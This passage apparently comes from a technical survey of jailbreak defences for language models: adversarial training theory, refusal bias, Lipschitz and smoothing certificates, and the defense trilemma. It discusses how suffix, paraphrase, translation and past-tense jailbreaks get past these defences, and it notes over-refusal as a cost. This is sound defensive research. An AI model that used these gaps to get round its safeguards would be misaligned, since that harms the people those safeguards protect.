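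Defences can also carry over directly. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) applies adversarial training inside LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, during instruction tuning. It also tests image encoders that other teams had adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 4/255. The tasks are captioning and question answering, and an attack succeeds if it makes a correct answer wrong. This setup is close to image classification, so the lessons about smoothness are most likely to hold here.

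Zou and colleagues tested attacks with a different goal, making a model comply with harmful requests. They added circuit breakers to a version of LLaVA and used 1,000 steps of PGD to find images that would make it comply with 133 such requests. Changes to the image were limited to 32/255, four times the usual limit for classifiers. Compliance fell by 84% relative to the original model, while scores on two tests of ordinary ability stayed within 0.5% of the original. They contrast this with image classifiers, which achieve such robustness only with a large loss of accuracy. But the two tasks differ, and Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers would not stop an attacker who only wants the model to mistake one object for another, because no label is harmful in itself. Schwinn and Geisler re-evaluated only the text models, so the 84% figure has not been checked in the same way.

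## Theory of why robustness to embedding changes might reach text

CAT trains a model on embedding changes that are almost certainly too small to turn one token into another, yet the trained model resists attacks that swap and append whole tokens. Fu and Wang gave the first theoretical account of why this might happen.

### A language model reduced to regression

They replace the language model with one simple enough to solve on paper and study in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Each prompt consists of N worked examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q. The inputs are random vectors from a normal distribution with covariance Λ, and every label in a prompt follows the same hidden rule, y = wᵀx. The vector w differs from prompt to prompt, so the model has to infer it from the examples to predict the query's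 label.

The model has an embedding matrix E, which maps each input x to Ex, and one layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. In training, an attacker adds a vector of length at most ε to each embedded example to maximize the squared prediction error. This represents CAT. At test time, the attacker instead changes the raw inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each, which represents a jailbreak suffix. Neither attack changes the labels or the query.

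To connect this with text, one can write each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the token's embedding. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that swapping one token for another moves the one-hot vector by √2. A test ball with ρ = √2 therefore contains every possible swap, even if the training ball around the embedding contains none.

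The worst-case training loss has no convenient formula, so Fu and Wang minimise an upper bound on it. For a given embedding matrix, the trained model predicts

ŷ = (1/N) (Σ yᵢxᵢᵀ) Eᵀ (EΓΛEᵀ + Tr(Λ)ε²I)⁻¹ EΛ x_q

where Γ is close to Λ when there are many examples, I is the identity matrix and Tr(Λ) is the sum of the input variances. The ε² term plays the same role as the penalty in ridge regression, a standard method that deliberately shrinks its estimates to make them more stable.

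The formula is easier to read for one-dimensional inputs with variance 1 and many examples. E is then a single number e, and the prediction is about

ŷ ≈ s · w · x_q, with s = e²/(e² + ε²)

Without adversarial training, ε = 0 and s = 1, so the prediction is right. With e = 1 and ε = 1, s = 1/2. The factor s also multiplies any shift an attacker causes by altering the examples. Adversarial training therefore makes this model smoother, because its output changes less for a given change in the prompt.

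A small training ball is enough for this model because, with the labels fixed, the prediction is a linear function of the example inputs. Its slope is therefore the same everywhere, so any reduction in slope within 0.05 of an input also applies at a distance of √2. The slope of a deep network can vary from one input to another. Walter and colleagues saw that an image classifier's loss can be almost constant close to an image and rise sharply a little further away.

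### The robust generalisation bound

Fu and Wang measure robustness by the average of half the squared error under the test attack, and prove that this risk is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The O(·) notation leaves out constant factors. The σᵢ are the singular values of E, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger training radius ε lowers the bound. Once ε is much larger than σ_min, doubling ε divides the first term by about 16. Fu and Wang conclude that this "clearly explains" why CAT protects against attacks on text.

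The proof seems to be missing a factor of M. The attack's squared effect involves M labels and M separate perturbations, so the bound should have M² where it has M. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional with variance 1, E is 1, and an attacker moves all 100 examples by 10 each. Without adversarial training, the true risk is more than 30, but the bound with its constants filled in is only about 3. Restoring the factor raises the bound to about 98 without changing its dependence on ε.

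A more serious problem is that the bound does not reflect accuracy. Its last term is Tr(Λ), and a model that always outputs zero has a risk of ½Tr(Λ), so the bound is never below twice the risk of a model that has learned nothing. The bound also keeps falling as ε grows, even though the trained model outputs zero for every input when ε is very large. Image classifiers can similarly collapse to a constant output when the perturbation ball is too large.

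In the one-dimensional model, the true risk can rise while the bound falls. Suppose an attacker moves a fifth of several thousand examples by one standard deviation each. Without adversarial training, the worst prediction is off by about 16% of the correct answer. With adversarial training at e = ε = 1, the attack's effect halves to 8%, but the prediction is already 50% too small before the attack, so the total error is 58%. The risk rises from about 0.01 to 0.17, while the bound falls from 2.0 to 1.3.

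The theory also cannot predict what radius a language model needs. Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, the embedding matrix stretches all directions equally, and the radius is 0.05 times the average embedding length, which is CAT's setting for Mistral. Under the theory, adversarial training with many examples would shrink the response by 0.25% in one dimension, by half in 20 dimensions, and by a factor of about 42,000 in 4,096 dimensions, a common embedding size for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model of that size would output almost zero for every input. But real models trained with CAT remain usable at this radius, and Hu and colleagues even trained with an effectively unlimited one.

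The solution also holds only for a fixed embedding matrix E, although the theory treats E as trainable. If training can enlarge E, a fixed ε becomes small in comparison, and the model can reduce the training loss without becoming less sensitive to its raw inputs. LAT has the same problem when its radius isn't scaled to the size of the activations.

### Singular values and ER-CAT

Based on the bound, Fu and Wang recommend that a robust model's embedding matrix have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Large singular values raise the bound's numerator, and a small σ_min lowers its denominator.

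The advice about large singular values makes sense. If E stretches a direction by a factor σ, an embedding ball of radius ε covers input changes of only ε/σ in that direction, so training protects it less. The same reasoning suggests that a small singular value should help, and the exact solution confirms this. Consider two input directions with variance 1, singular values of 1 and 0.1, ε = 0.1 and many examples. The attack's squared effect is proportional to the sum of the squared responses in the two directions. This sum is 1.07, but the proof bounds it by about 1,100 because it applies the worst direction's denominator to both. Raising the smaller singular value to 1 lowers the proof's bound to 1.9 but raises the sum itself to 1.9. The change would also make unattacked predictions more accurate, but the proof drops the term that measures this.

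Fu and Wang's method, embedding-regularised continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT), adds a penalty to the CAT loss:

β · Σ (σᵢ − σ̄)²

where σ̄ is the average singular value. They tested it on six models with 100 harmful requests and six attacks, submitting each attack prompt five times. Four of the attacks append a string of 20 tokens: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a gradient-based method called AutoDAN, which is different from the genetic algorithm of that name. The other two are PAIR and DeepInception, a role-play template. The table gives the average success rate over all six. Usefulness is the rate at which a judge model prefers the answers to those of an older OpenAI model, corrected for length.

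| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Usefulness: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
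| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT was clearly more robust than CAT on Llama-2 and Qwen, but slightly less useful. On Vicuna and Mistral it was much more useful but slightly less robust, and on Vicuna it did worse against all six attacks. On Llama-3.1 it lost 16 points of usefulness without becoming more robust on average. Fu and Wang describe the overall result as a better trade-off, which is fair for four of the six models.

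These results are weak evidence for the theory, however, because the two methods also differed in the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which was 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT. The smaller weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust, as happened with Vicuna and Mistral. Running CAT at 0.1 would separate the effect of this weight from that of the penalty. Varying the penalty's weight β from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on robustness or usefulness. Fu and Wang attribute this to the optimiser, which rescales gradients and so partly cancels changes in the loss weights. ER-CAT did bring the singular values closer together, though by less than Fu and Wang had hoped.

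### Short suffixes and long attacks

Attackers can make a suffix attack stronger by using a longer string, but long strings are expensive to generate during training. Fu and colleagues asked how long the training strings have to be. Their model is the same kind of linear regression without the embedding matrix. An attacker appends M extra examples to the prompt and perturbs each of them. If training uses M_train such examples and the test attack uses M_test, the risk is at most

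O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test²/M_train⁴)

where d is the dimension of the inputs. The exponents come from the same shrinkage as before. The attack's squared effect grows with M_test². Training adds a penalty that grows with M_train², the response shrinks in inverse proportion to it, and the squared response therefore falls as M_train⁴. To keep the last term constant, M_train has to grow only with the square root of M_test. Doubling the length of the training suffix makes up for an attack four times as long.

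The proof assumes that the radius grows like √d, which is about the length of the inputs. It therefore covers perturbations as large as a whole token and doesn't help explain CAT's small ball. Its bound also has a similar weakness to the other one, since it never falls below four times the risk of always answering zero.

Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models on GCG strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of 5 to 120 tokens. Training on 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30% on every model. It took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens. The correlation between GCG attack success and √M_test/M_train was above 0.7 on every model. For GCQ, an attack not used in training, the correlation was about 0.7 on Mistral, Llama-2 and Qwen but zero on Llama-3. Two other unseen attacks showed little correlation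 on most models, mainly because they hardly ever succeeded after training.

The experiments support the practical advice better than they support the square root. Any ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length would correlate with attack success. Over the 48 combinations of lengths tested, √M_test/M_train has a correlation of 0.96 with plain M_test/M_train, so it is hard to tell from the data which ratio predicts attack success better. The 48 points for each model also come from only six trained versions, which makes the reported p-values too small.

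Results differed for attacks that don't use a suffix, such as PAIR. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token strings, and stayed between 42% and 55% for every longer length. On Qwen it fell from 71% to 20% and then stayed between 17% and 26%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of attack work by different mechanisms. Training evidently gave some protection against rewritten requests, and that protection didn't depend on how much of the prompt the training attack controlled.

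### Paraphrases, translations and the position of the attack

The regression theory is consistent with the findings that CAT protects against GCG, that training on short suffixes helps, and that both often come with a less useful model. Fu and Wang also trained Vicuna with radii from 0 to 0.1, and found that the model's usefulness under CAT fell rapidly as the radius grew. The one-dimensional model has the same trade-off, because the factor that weakens the attack also weakens the correct answer.

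The linear model adds up the contributions of its examples and ignores their order, so it wrongly predicts that the protection will be the same wherever the altered examples are. Howe and colleagues trained classifiers on strings at the end of a text, and these classifiers did not reliably resist strings at the start. Real transformers encode position, and the classifiers apparently learned to use it.

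Paraphrased and translated requests are even harder for the theory to represent. A translation changes nearly every token, including those that state the request, but the attacker in the theory doesn't change the query or the labels. One could treat a translation as a large perturbation of all the examples, but the bound would be too high to be informative, and it would be just as high for meaningless text at the same distance.

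The theory also leaves out the most likely cause of these failures, which is poor coverage of prompts in training. It averages the training loss over the whole distribution of prompts, so training in effect covers every kind of prompt in the test. Real adversarial training uses a limited set of harmful requests, and Hu and colleagues attribute the past-tense and translation jailbreaks to this poor coverage. Because the regression theory has zero coverage error by construction, it can't account for the natural-sounding prompts that still break CAT models.

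The task also differs. The attacker in the theory wants any wrong number, while a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of answer. Regression also has no equivalent of a refusal, which is a single response that is safe for every harmful prompt.

### A greater tendency to refuse

Distance in embedding space may matter less than what an attack does inside the model. Yu and colleagues argue that jailbreaks generally work by suppressing the refusal feature, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing a single direction was enough to disable refusal in each of four models. If CAT's embedding attack, which searches for whatever makes a harmful answer more probable, suppresses the same feature, then training would teach the model to refuse even when its internal evidence of harm is weak. A GCG string that weakens this evidence would then also fail, however far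 it lies from the training ball. Abbas and Petrova found that LAT, at least, changes how a model represents refusal.

In its simplest form, this explanation is that the model becomes readier to refuse anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signals from noise, offers a way to check. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and FA the share of harmless ones, and let z convert a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Then

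d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Discriminability, d′, is high when the model separates the two kinds of request well, and the criterion, c, is low when it refuses readily. A general shift towards refusal lowers c but leaves d′ unchanged.

The original CAT experiments provide the numbers needed for GCG, if every failed attack counts as a refusal. Each share is based on 40 requests, and the calculation uses the standard correction for shares of 0% or 100%.

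| Model | Version | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | original | 30% | 0% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| | CAT | 95% | 0% | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | original | 75% | 2.5% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| | CAT | 95% | 35% | 1.9 | −0.6 |

On Phi-3-mini, a general shift towards refusal accounts for the whole gain. The small drop in d′ could be chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. On Gemma, d′ more than doubled, so CAT made the model better at distinguishing attacked harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, also fell, but only because it is measured from the midpoint between the two groups, and the harmful group had moved. Greater readiness to refuse therefore can't explain the whole gain on Gemma.

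A comparison across models supports the same conclusion. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The models differ in many other ways, so refusing more could still reduce harmful compliance in any one of them, but it clearly doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests.

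The tendency may instead attach to particular wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful training requests and removed the harmful parts, leaving harmless events and phrases that ask for help. After safety training, a Llama 3 model often refused these remnants, but less often as researchers rephrased them to be less like the training requests. It was also more likely to refuse harmless requests whose internal activations were close to those of the remnants. This was ordinary safety training without perturbations. If adversarial training strengthens the same associations, it would protect well against a harmful request with a string appended, which keeps the familiar wording, but not against a translation or past-tense version, which removes it. The regression theory cannot explain this difference.

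Researchers could distinguish smoothing from a greater tendency to refuse by reversing the attack and searching for small changes that make a model refuse a harmless request. This reversed attack becomes harder if training smooths the model, but easier if training makes it more likely to refuse in general. Suppose the model refuses when a score exceeds 0, a harmless request scores −5, and the best attack can raise the score by 6, so the attack succeeds before training. If training halves the model's sensitivity, the attack raises the score by only 3 and fails. If training instead adds 4 to every score, the request starts at −1 and an increase of just over 1 is enough.

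CAT perturbs only harmful requests, so if the reversed attack is exactly as hard as before, training may have either raised the scores of harmful requests alone or smoothed the model only around them. Comparing the log-odds of refusal on harmful requests before and after training, with and without an attack, would distinguish these possibilities.

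## Lipschitz bounds and guarantees for transformers and text

Dividing an image classifier's margin by its Lipschitz constant gives a distance within which no attack, known or unknown, can change the decision. A similar guarantee for a chat model would need a finite and reasonably small Lipschitz constant for the transformer, and a measure of distance that suits text.

### Why attention has no global Lipschitz constant

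Self-attention mixes information between positions by scoring each token against every token in the prompt, using softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputting a weighted average of the tokens' vectors. Each score is a product of two inputs, so the effect of changing one depends on the size of the other.

Suppose three tokens have the one-number embeddings 0, c and −c, and the attention score of a pair is the product of their embeddings. The first token's scores are all 0, so every token gets a weight of 1/3 and the output is 0. Raising the first embedding slightly above 0 shifts weight from −c to c, and the output initially rises at a rate of (2c² + 1)/3. This rate is 1 when c = 1, 67 when c = 10 and 6,667 when c = 100, so no single Lipschitz constant bounds it for all inputs. Luo and colleagues trace the general proof to work from 2021. Real prompts of limited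 length form a finite set, so a finite constant exists for them, but it may be enormous.

Bounds that hold near a particular input are more informative. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, prove that the Jacobian J of one attention head satisfies

‖J‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖² ‖A‖ · s)

where X contains the input vectors, A and W are the weights that produce the scores and the outputs, P is the table of attention weights, and s is the largest sensitivity of the softmax step for any token. Earlier bounds left out the attention weights. Yudin and colleagues show that s is at most the largest value, over all tokens, of

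p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are a token's two largest attention weights. This is 0.5 when attention is split evenly between two tokens, about 0.02 when one token gets 99% and another 1%, and 0.01 when 100 tokens get equal shares. Attention is therefore least sensitive when it is either concentrated on one token or spread over many.

In a large image transformer with 196 positions, the new bound was tighter than the earlier ones across all heads and layers. But in the worst case it grows in proportion to the number of positions, while one earlier bound grows with the square root, so the new bound may not be tighter for prompts of thousands of tokens. Concentrated attention also lowers sensitivity only locally, a weakness it shares with confident image classifiers. A 99-to-1 split corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and an attack that closes this gap makes the softmax as sensitive as it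 can be.

Yudin and colleagues also turned the bound into a training penalty, JaSMin, which adds to the loss the logarithm of p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂) for the most sensitive token in each head. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty considerably reduced the measured local Lipschitz constant of an image transformer but added little robustness against a strong attack. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%, while accuracy under four steps of PGD at 4/255 rose from 13.1% to 18.9%. Clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

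The JaSMin paper does not test the penalty on language models. A second version of the penalty, which encourages attention to spread evenly over the top k tokens, doesn't work directly in models that generate text. In those models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first few have fewer than k tokens to attend to.

### Transformers trained under an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) designed transformers that keep a known global bound throughout training. They calculate the bound by combining the constants of the model's parts, so every part needs a limit. In a standard transformer, each block adds its output to its input. If the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 24 such blocks in a row can reach 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Newhouse and colleagues replaced the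 sum with a weighted average, which keeps the constant at 1. They also scaled down the attention scores, removed layer normalisation (a step that rescales activations), and limited how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector.

The table shows their results for models with 145 million parameters trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of held-out tokens that the model predicts correctly.

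| Stretch limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| none (standard baseline) | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

A Lipschitz bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to be useful. If the most likely token's score leads by 10, the guaranteed distance is around 10⁻²⁶³. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding such a small number to an ordinary embedding value doesn't change it, and the guarantee covers only the unaltered prompt.

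Even the bound of 10 is weak for text. Newhouse and colleagues measure vectors and changes to them by root mean square, a kind of average over the entries, and cap embeddings at a size of 1. Two full-sized embeddings at right angles are √2 apart, so swapping one for the other could change the next-token scores by about 14 on the same measure, and individual scores by much more. A lead of 14 already means that the model considers one token over a million times as likely as another, so few predictions would have a large enough margin to be guaranteed against such a swap.

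These bounds may be far above the models' true sensitivity. Suppose one layer multiplies the first entry of a vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so multiplying the constants gives a bound of 100. But the two layers together leave every vector unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With 100 such pairs in a row, the bound is 10²⁰⁰ and the true constant is still 1.

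Newhouse and colleagues found some evidence that such bounds are loose. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. But small activations don't imply low sensitivity, because a function can stay between −1 and 1 and still switch abruptly between them. Gradients measured at particular prompts, such as those used to estimate the local Lipschitzness of safety-tuned models, give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the true value could lie anywhere between that and the upper bound.

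Enforced Lipschitz bounds worked better in small networks than in larger ones. Two simple image classifiers both had about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but one had a bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. The classifier with the lower bound lost accuracy more gradually as attacks grew stronger. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. In larger models, the bound grows rapidly with depth unless every matrix has a stretch limit of 1, and Newhouse and colleagues could not get good performance under that limit.

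### Measuring distance in edits

The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It can compare texts of different lengths, so it also applies when a string is appended to a text.

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) adapts the margin guarantee to text classifiers by measuring changes to the input in Levenshtein distance. Its method, LipsLev, finds a constant G such that one edit changes the gap between two class scores by at most G. Dividing the gap by G and rounding down gives the number of edits that cannot change the decision. With a gap of 2.6 and G = 1, no two edits can change the class.

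LipsLev calculates G by multiplying the constants of the layers. The layers after the first work with vectors, where character edits can't be counted, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues use a related distance for sequences of vectors. Inserting or deleting a vector adds its length to the total, and replacing one vector with another adds the distance between the two. The embedding layer's constant is the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between two embeddings, whichever is larger. They then train the classifier with its overall constant held at 1, so that a single run gives both the decision and the guarantee.

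On AG-News, a set of short news items sorted by topic, LipsLev achieved a verified accuracy of 38.80% for one character edit and 13.93% for two. Verified accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly and whose label is guaranteed not to change under that many edits. LipsLev was at least 10,000 times faster than earlier methods. One earlier method placed a box around all the embeddings that an edit could produce. Because the edit could put any character in any position, the box contained every text of the same length, and no useful classifier can give all of those the same label.

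LipsLev applies to convolutional classifiers, in which each layer combines only neighbouring characters. Extending it to a transformer would require a usable Lipschitz constant for attention. The number of edits is also a problem, since appending a 20-token GCG string normally takes dozens of character edits.

Edit distance does not match meaning, and a better Lipschitz constant would not fix that. Changing "bomb" to "comb" in "How do I make a bomb?" takes one edit and makes the request harmless. "What are the steps for building an explosive device?" asks for the same thing as the original question but is 31 characters longer, so it is at least 31 edits away. A guarantee that covers enough edits to include this paraphrase would also require the model to refuse the question about the comb.

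### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without a bound on the network's own Lipschitz constant. In vision, it adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. Two similar images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so the votes cannot differ much, however erratic the classifier is. If the classifier labels a share p of the copies correctly, then after an attack of size d in ordinary straight-line distance, the share is still at least

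Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the correct label keeps its majority against any change smaller than 0.64. In effect, the noise imposes a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ on Φ⁻¹(p).

Defences for text replace, hide or delete parts of the prompt at random, because adding Gaussian noise to a token does not produce another token. For example, *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) hides tokens from the attention mechanism, which leaves the remaining tokens in their original positions.

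#### SmoothLLM and unstable jailbreaks

*SmoothLLM* (2023) introduced a defence of the same name. It makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and runs the chat model on all of them. The defence holds if the attack fails on at least half of the copies. If it fails on each copy independently with probability α, the defence holds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

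where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, the probability is 99.4% when α = 0.8 but only 37% when α = 0.4. Voting helps if most copies block the attack and can hurt if most do not.

To calculate α, the paper assumes that the attack string is k-unstable, which means that changing k or more of its characters always makes the attack fail. Then α is the probability that a copy has at least k changes in the string. The binomial formula is sound, but the proof doesn't establish the assumption, which depends on how a particular model responds to a particular string.

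*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) relaxes the assumption by allowing a small fraction ε of the altered strings to still work. If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, each copy blocks the attack with probability at least 0.72, and the guarantee for ten copies falls from 99.4% to 96.6%. A defender would still have to estimate ε from known attacks, and an attacker could look for strings with a higher ε. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a more general theoretical analysis of smoothing defences, including for closed models.

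SmoothLLM's guarantee works in almost the opposite way to an image guarantee. It requires the model to be sensitive around successful attacks, so that a few random changes to the prompt restore the refusal. This sensitivity is consistent with the steep refusal landscape that Hu, Chen and Ho found around many jailbreaks. But if adversarial training makes a model smoother, the attacks that still succeed may survive more random changes, which would weaken the guarantee. Such sensitivity is also implausible for fluent jailbreaks, since a paraphrase with a few typos usually keeps its meaning.

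#### Deleting words at random

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) makes no assumption about how fragile the classifier is. The method deletes each word of a text with a fixed probability, classifies the shortened copy, and repeats this thousands of times. If an attacker inserts r words and a copy loses all of them, that copy could equally have come from the original text. At a deletion rate of 90%, a copy loses all r inserted words with probability 0.9ʳ, or 53% for six words.

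This overlap gives a guarantee against r insertions, deletions or substitutions of words in any combination. If a and b are the shares of votes for the winning class and the runner-up, then

r = log(1 − (a − b)/2) / log(deletion rate), rounded down

With a = 0.95, b = 0.05 and a 90% deletion rate, r is 5, and even a unanimous vote raises it only to 6. The table shows the results for RoBERTa classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained on texts with deleted words. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence.

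| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median word edits guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% | 93.3% | 2 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 6 |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% | 92.1% | 8 |

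These guarantees are far stronger than LipsLev's, and they apply to a transformer because the overlap argument doesn't depend on the network's internal structure. But each guarantee requires running the classifier 4,000 times and has a small chance of being wrong.

The method suits tasks where evidence is spread throughout the text. A spam message is still recognizable as spam with 90% of its words deleted. Accuracy fell most on film reviews, where Huang and colleagues suggest that single words such as "not" matter more. Harmful requests are often a single sentence, so deleting most of their words would usually remove the harmful meaning.

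#### Worst-case bounds for safety detectors

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied smoothing to detectors that label a prompt as harmful or safe. Their framework could in principle certify a chat model's answers, but they consider that difficult in practice. They treat the worst case as a packing problem in which an imaginary attacker chooses which noisy copies the detector gets right. The resulting bound is the best possible if the only limit on this choice is the detector's observed score on the original prompt.

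For noise that masks each token with probability β, the bound has a simple form. If the detector flags a share p of the masked copies, then after an attacker replaces d tokens it still flags at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.1, a single replacement can lower the share of flagged copies by 0.9, so even if every copy was flagged before, the guaranteed share afterwards is only 0.1. A guarantee is therefore possible only if the detector rejects a prompt when very few copies are flagged. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, or about one copy in 22,000. When they recalculated the results for thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5, the average guarantee fell to zero.

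At the low threshold, the best version of a GPT-4o detector had an average guarantee of 2.02 token replacements, based on a million noisy copies per prompt. The Llama-3-8B test also allowed changes within a padded region after the start of the prompt, and the average guarantee was 6.41 to 6.57 replacements, depending on the type of noise. A 20-token GCG string exceeds this, and the guarantee doesn't cover strings of arbitrary length.

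They chose the threshold using ordinary MT-Bench questions and warn that this does not give a general false-alarm rate. A detector that rejects a prompt after one alarm in 22,000 could easily reject many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Without a test on such requests, it is hard to know how much of the guarantee comes from over-refusal.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how large a guarantee should be. They marked the tokens that make each request harmful and found that removing about three was enough, on average, to make the request harmless. A detector that judges every prompt correctly could therefore have an average guarantee of at most 2.12 replacements. The GPT-4o detector is close to that limit. Any further gain would require flagging prompts that are no longer harmful, and the guarantee would still not cover most paraphrases.

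### The defense trilemma

In 2026 a group of researchers argued that one kind of complete guarantee is impossible. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which rewrite a prompt before it reaches the model. They give every prompt x a harm score f(x) and call it safe if the score is below a threshold τ. Their theorem is that a wrapper D cannot have all three of these properties:

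1. It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewrites.
2. It leaves safe prompts unchanged, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
3. It is complete, so f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous, that both safe and unsafe prompts exist, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it has no gaps. In a simple example, prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. By continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and the score there is not below the threshold. Bhatt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

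The failure may be harmless, because the theorem guarantees it only for a prompt exactly at the threshold. A stronger version shows that clearly unsafe prompts can also get through if the harm score rises steeply enough. Let K be the wrapper's Lipschitz constant and ℓ the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. At a distance δ from the unchanged boundary point, the wrapper can lower the score by at most ℓ(K + 1)δ. If K = 1 and ℓ = 1, the score drops by at most 0.2 at a distance of 0.1. If the score rises at a rate of 5 from the boundary point to a prompt at that distance, the prompt starts 0.5 above the threshold and ends at least 0.3 above it.

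Bhatt and colleagues took these values from a two-dimensional map of how Llama-3-8B responds to different styles of request, but had to assume a hypothetical wrapper to get K and ℓ. They also tested the theorem on a similar map of GPT-3.5 Turbo. One of the wrappers did nothing, so it was certain to fail. Another moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the harm score, and the theorem correctly predicted three of the 68 points that remained unsafe. Wrappers that jumped to safer points were more effective, and when the jumps were large enough, no unsafe points remained. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because these wrappers are discontinuous.

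The continuity assumption fits text poorly. Real prompts are separate points with nothing between them, so the space is not connected, and a wrapper can leave one prompt alone and completely rewrite its nearest neighbour. Bhatt and colleagues answer, correctly, that one can always draw a continuous function through a finite set of observed scores, but the boundary point may then lie between real prompts, where nobody can type it. The theorem also doesn't cover a filter that blocks prompts above a threshold, because blocking is a discontinuous change.

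They therefore prove a separate result for finite sets of prompts, without assuming continuity. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. Suppose it rewrites the bomb question as the comb question. The wrapper leaves the comb question unchanged because it is safe, so the model receives the same text in both cases.

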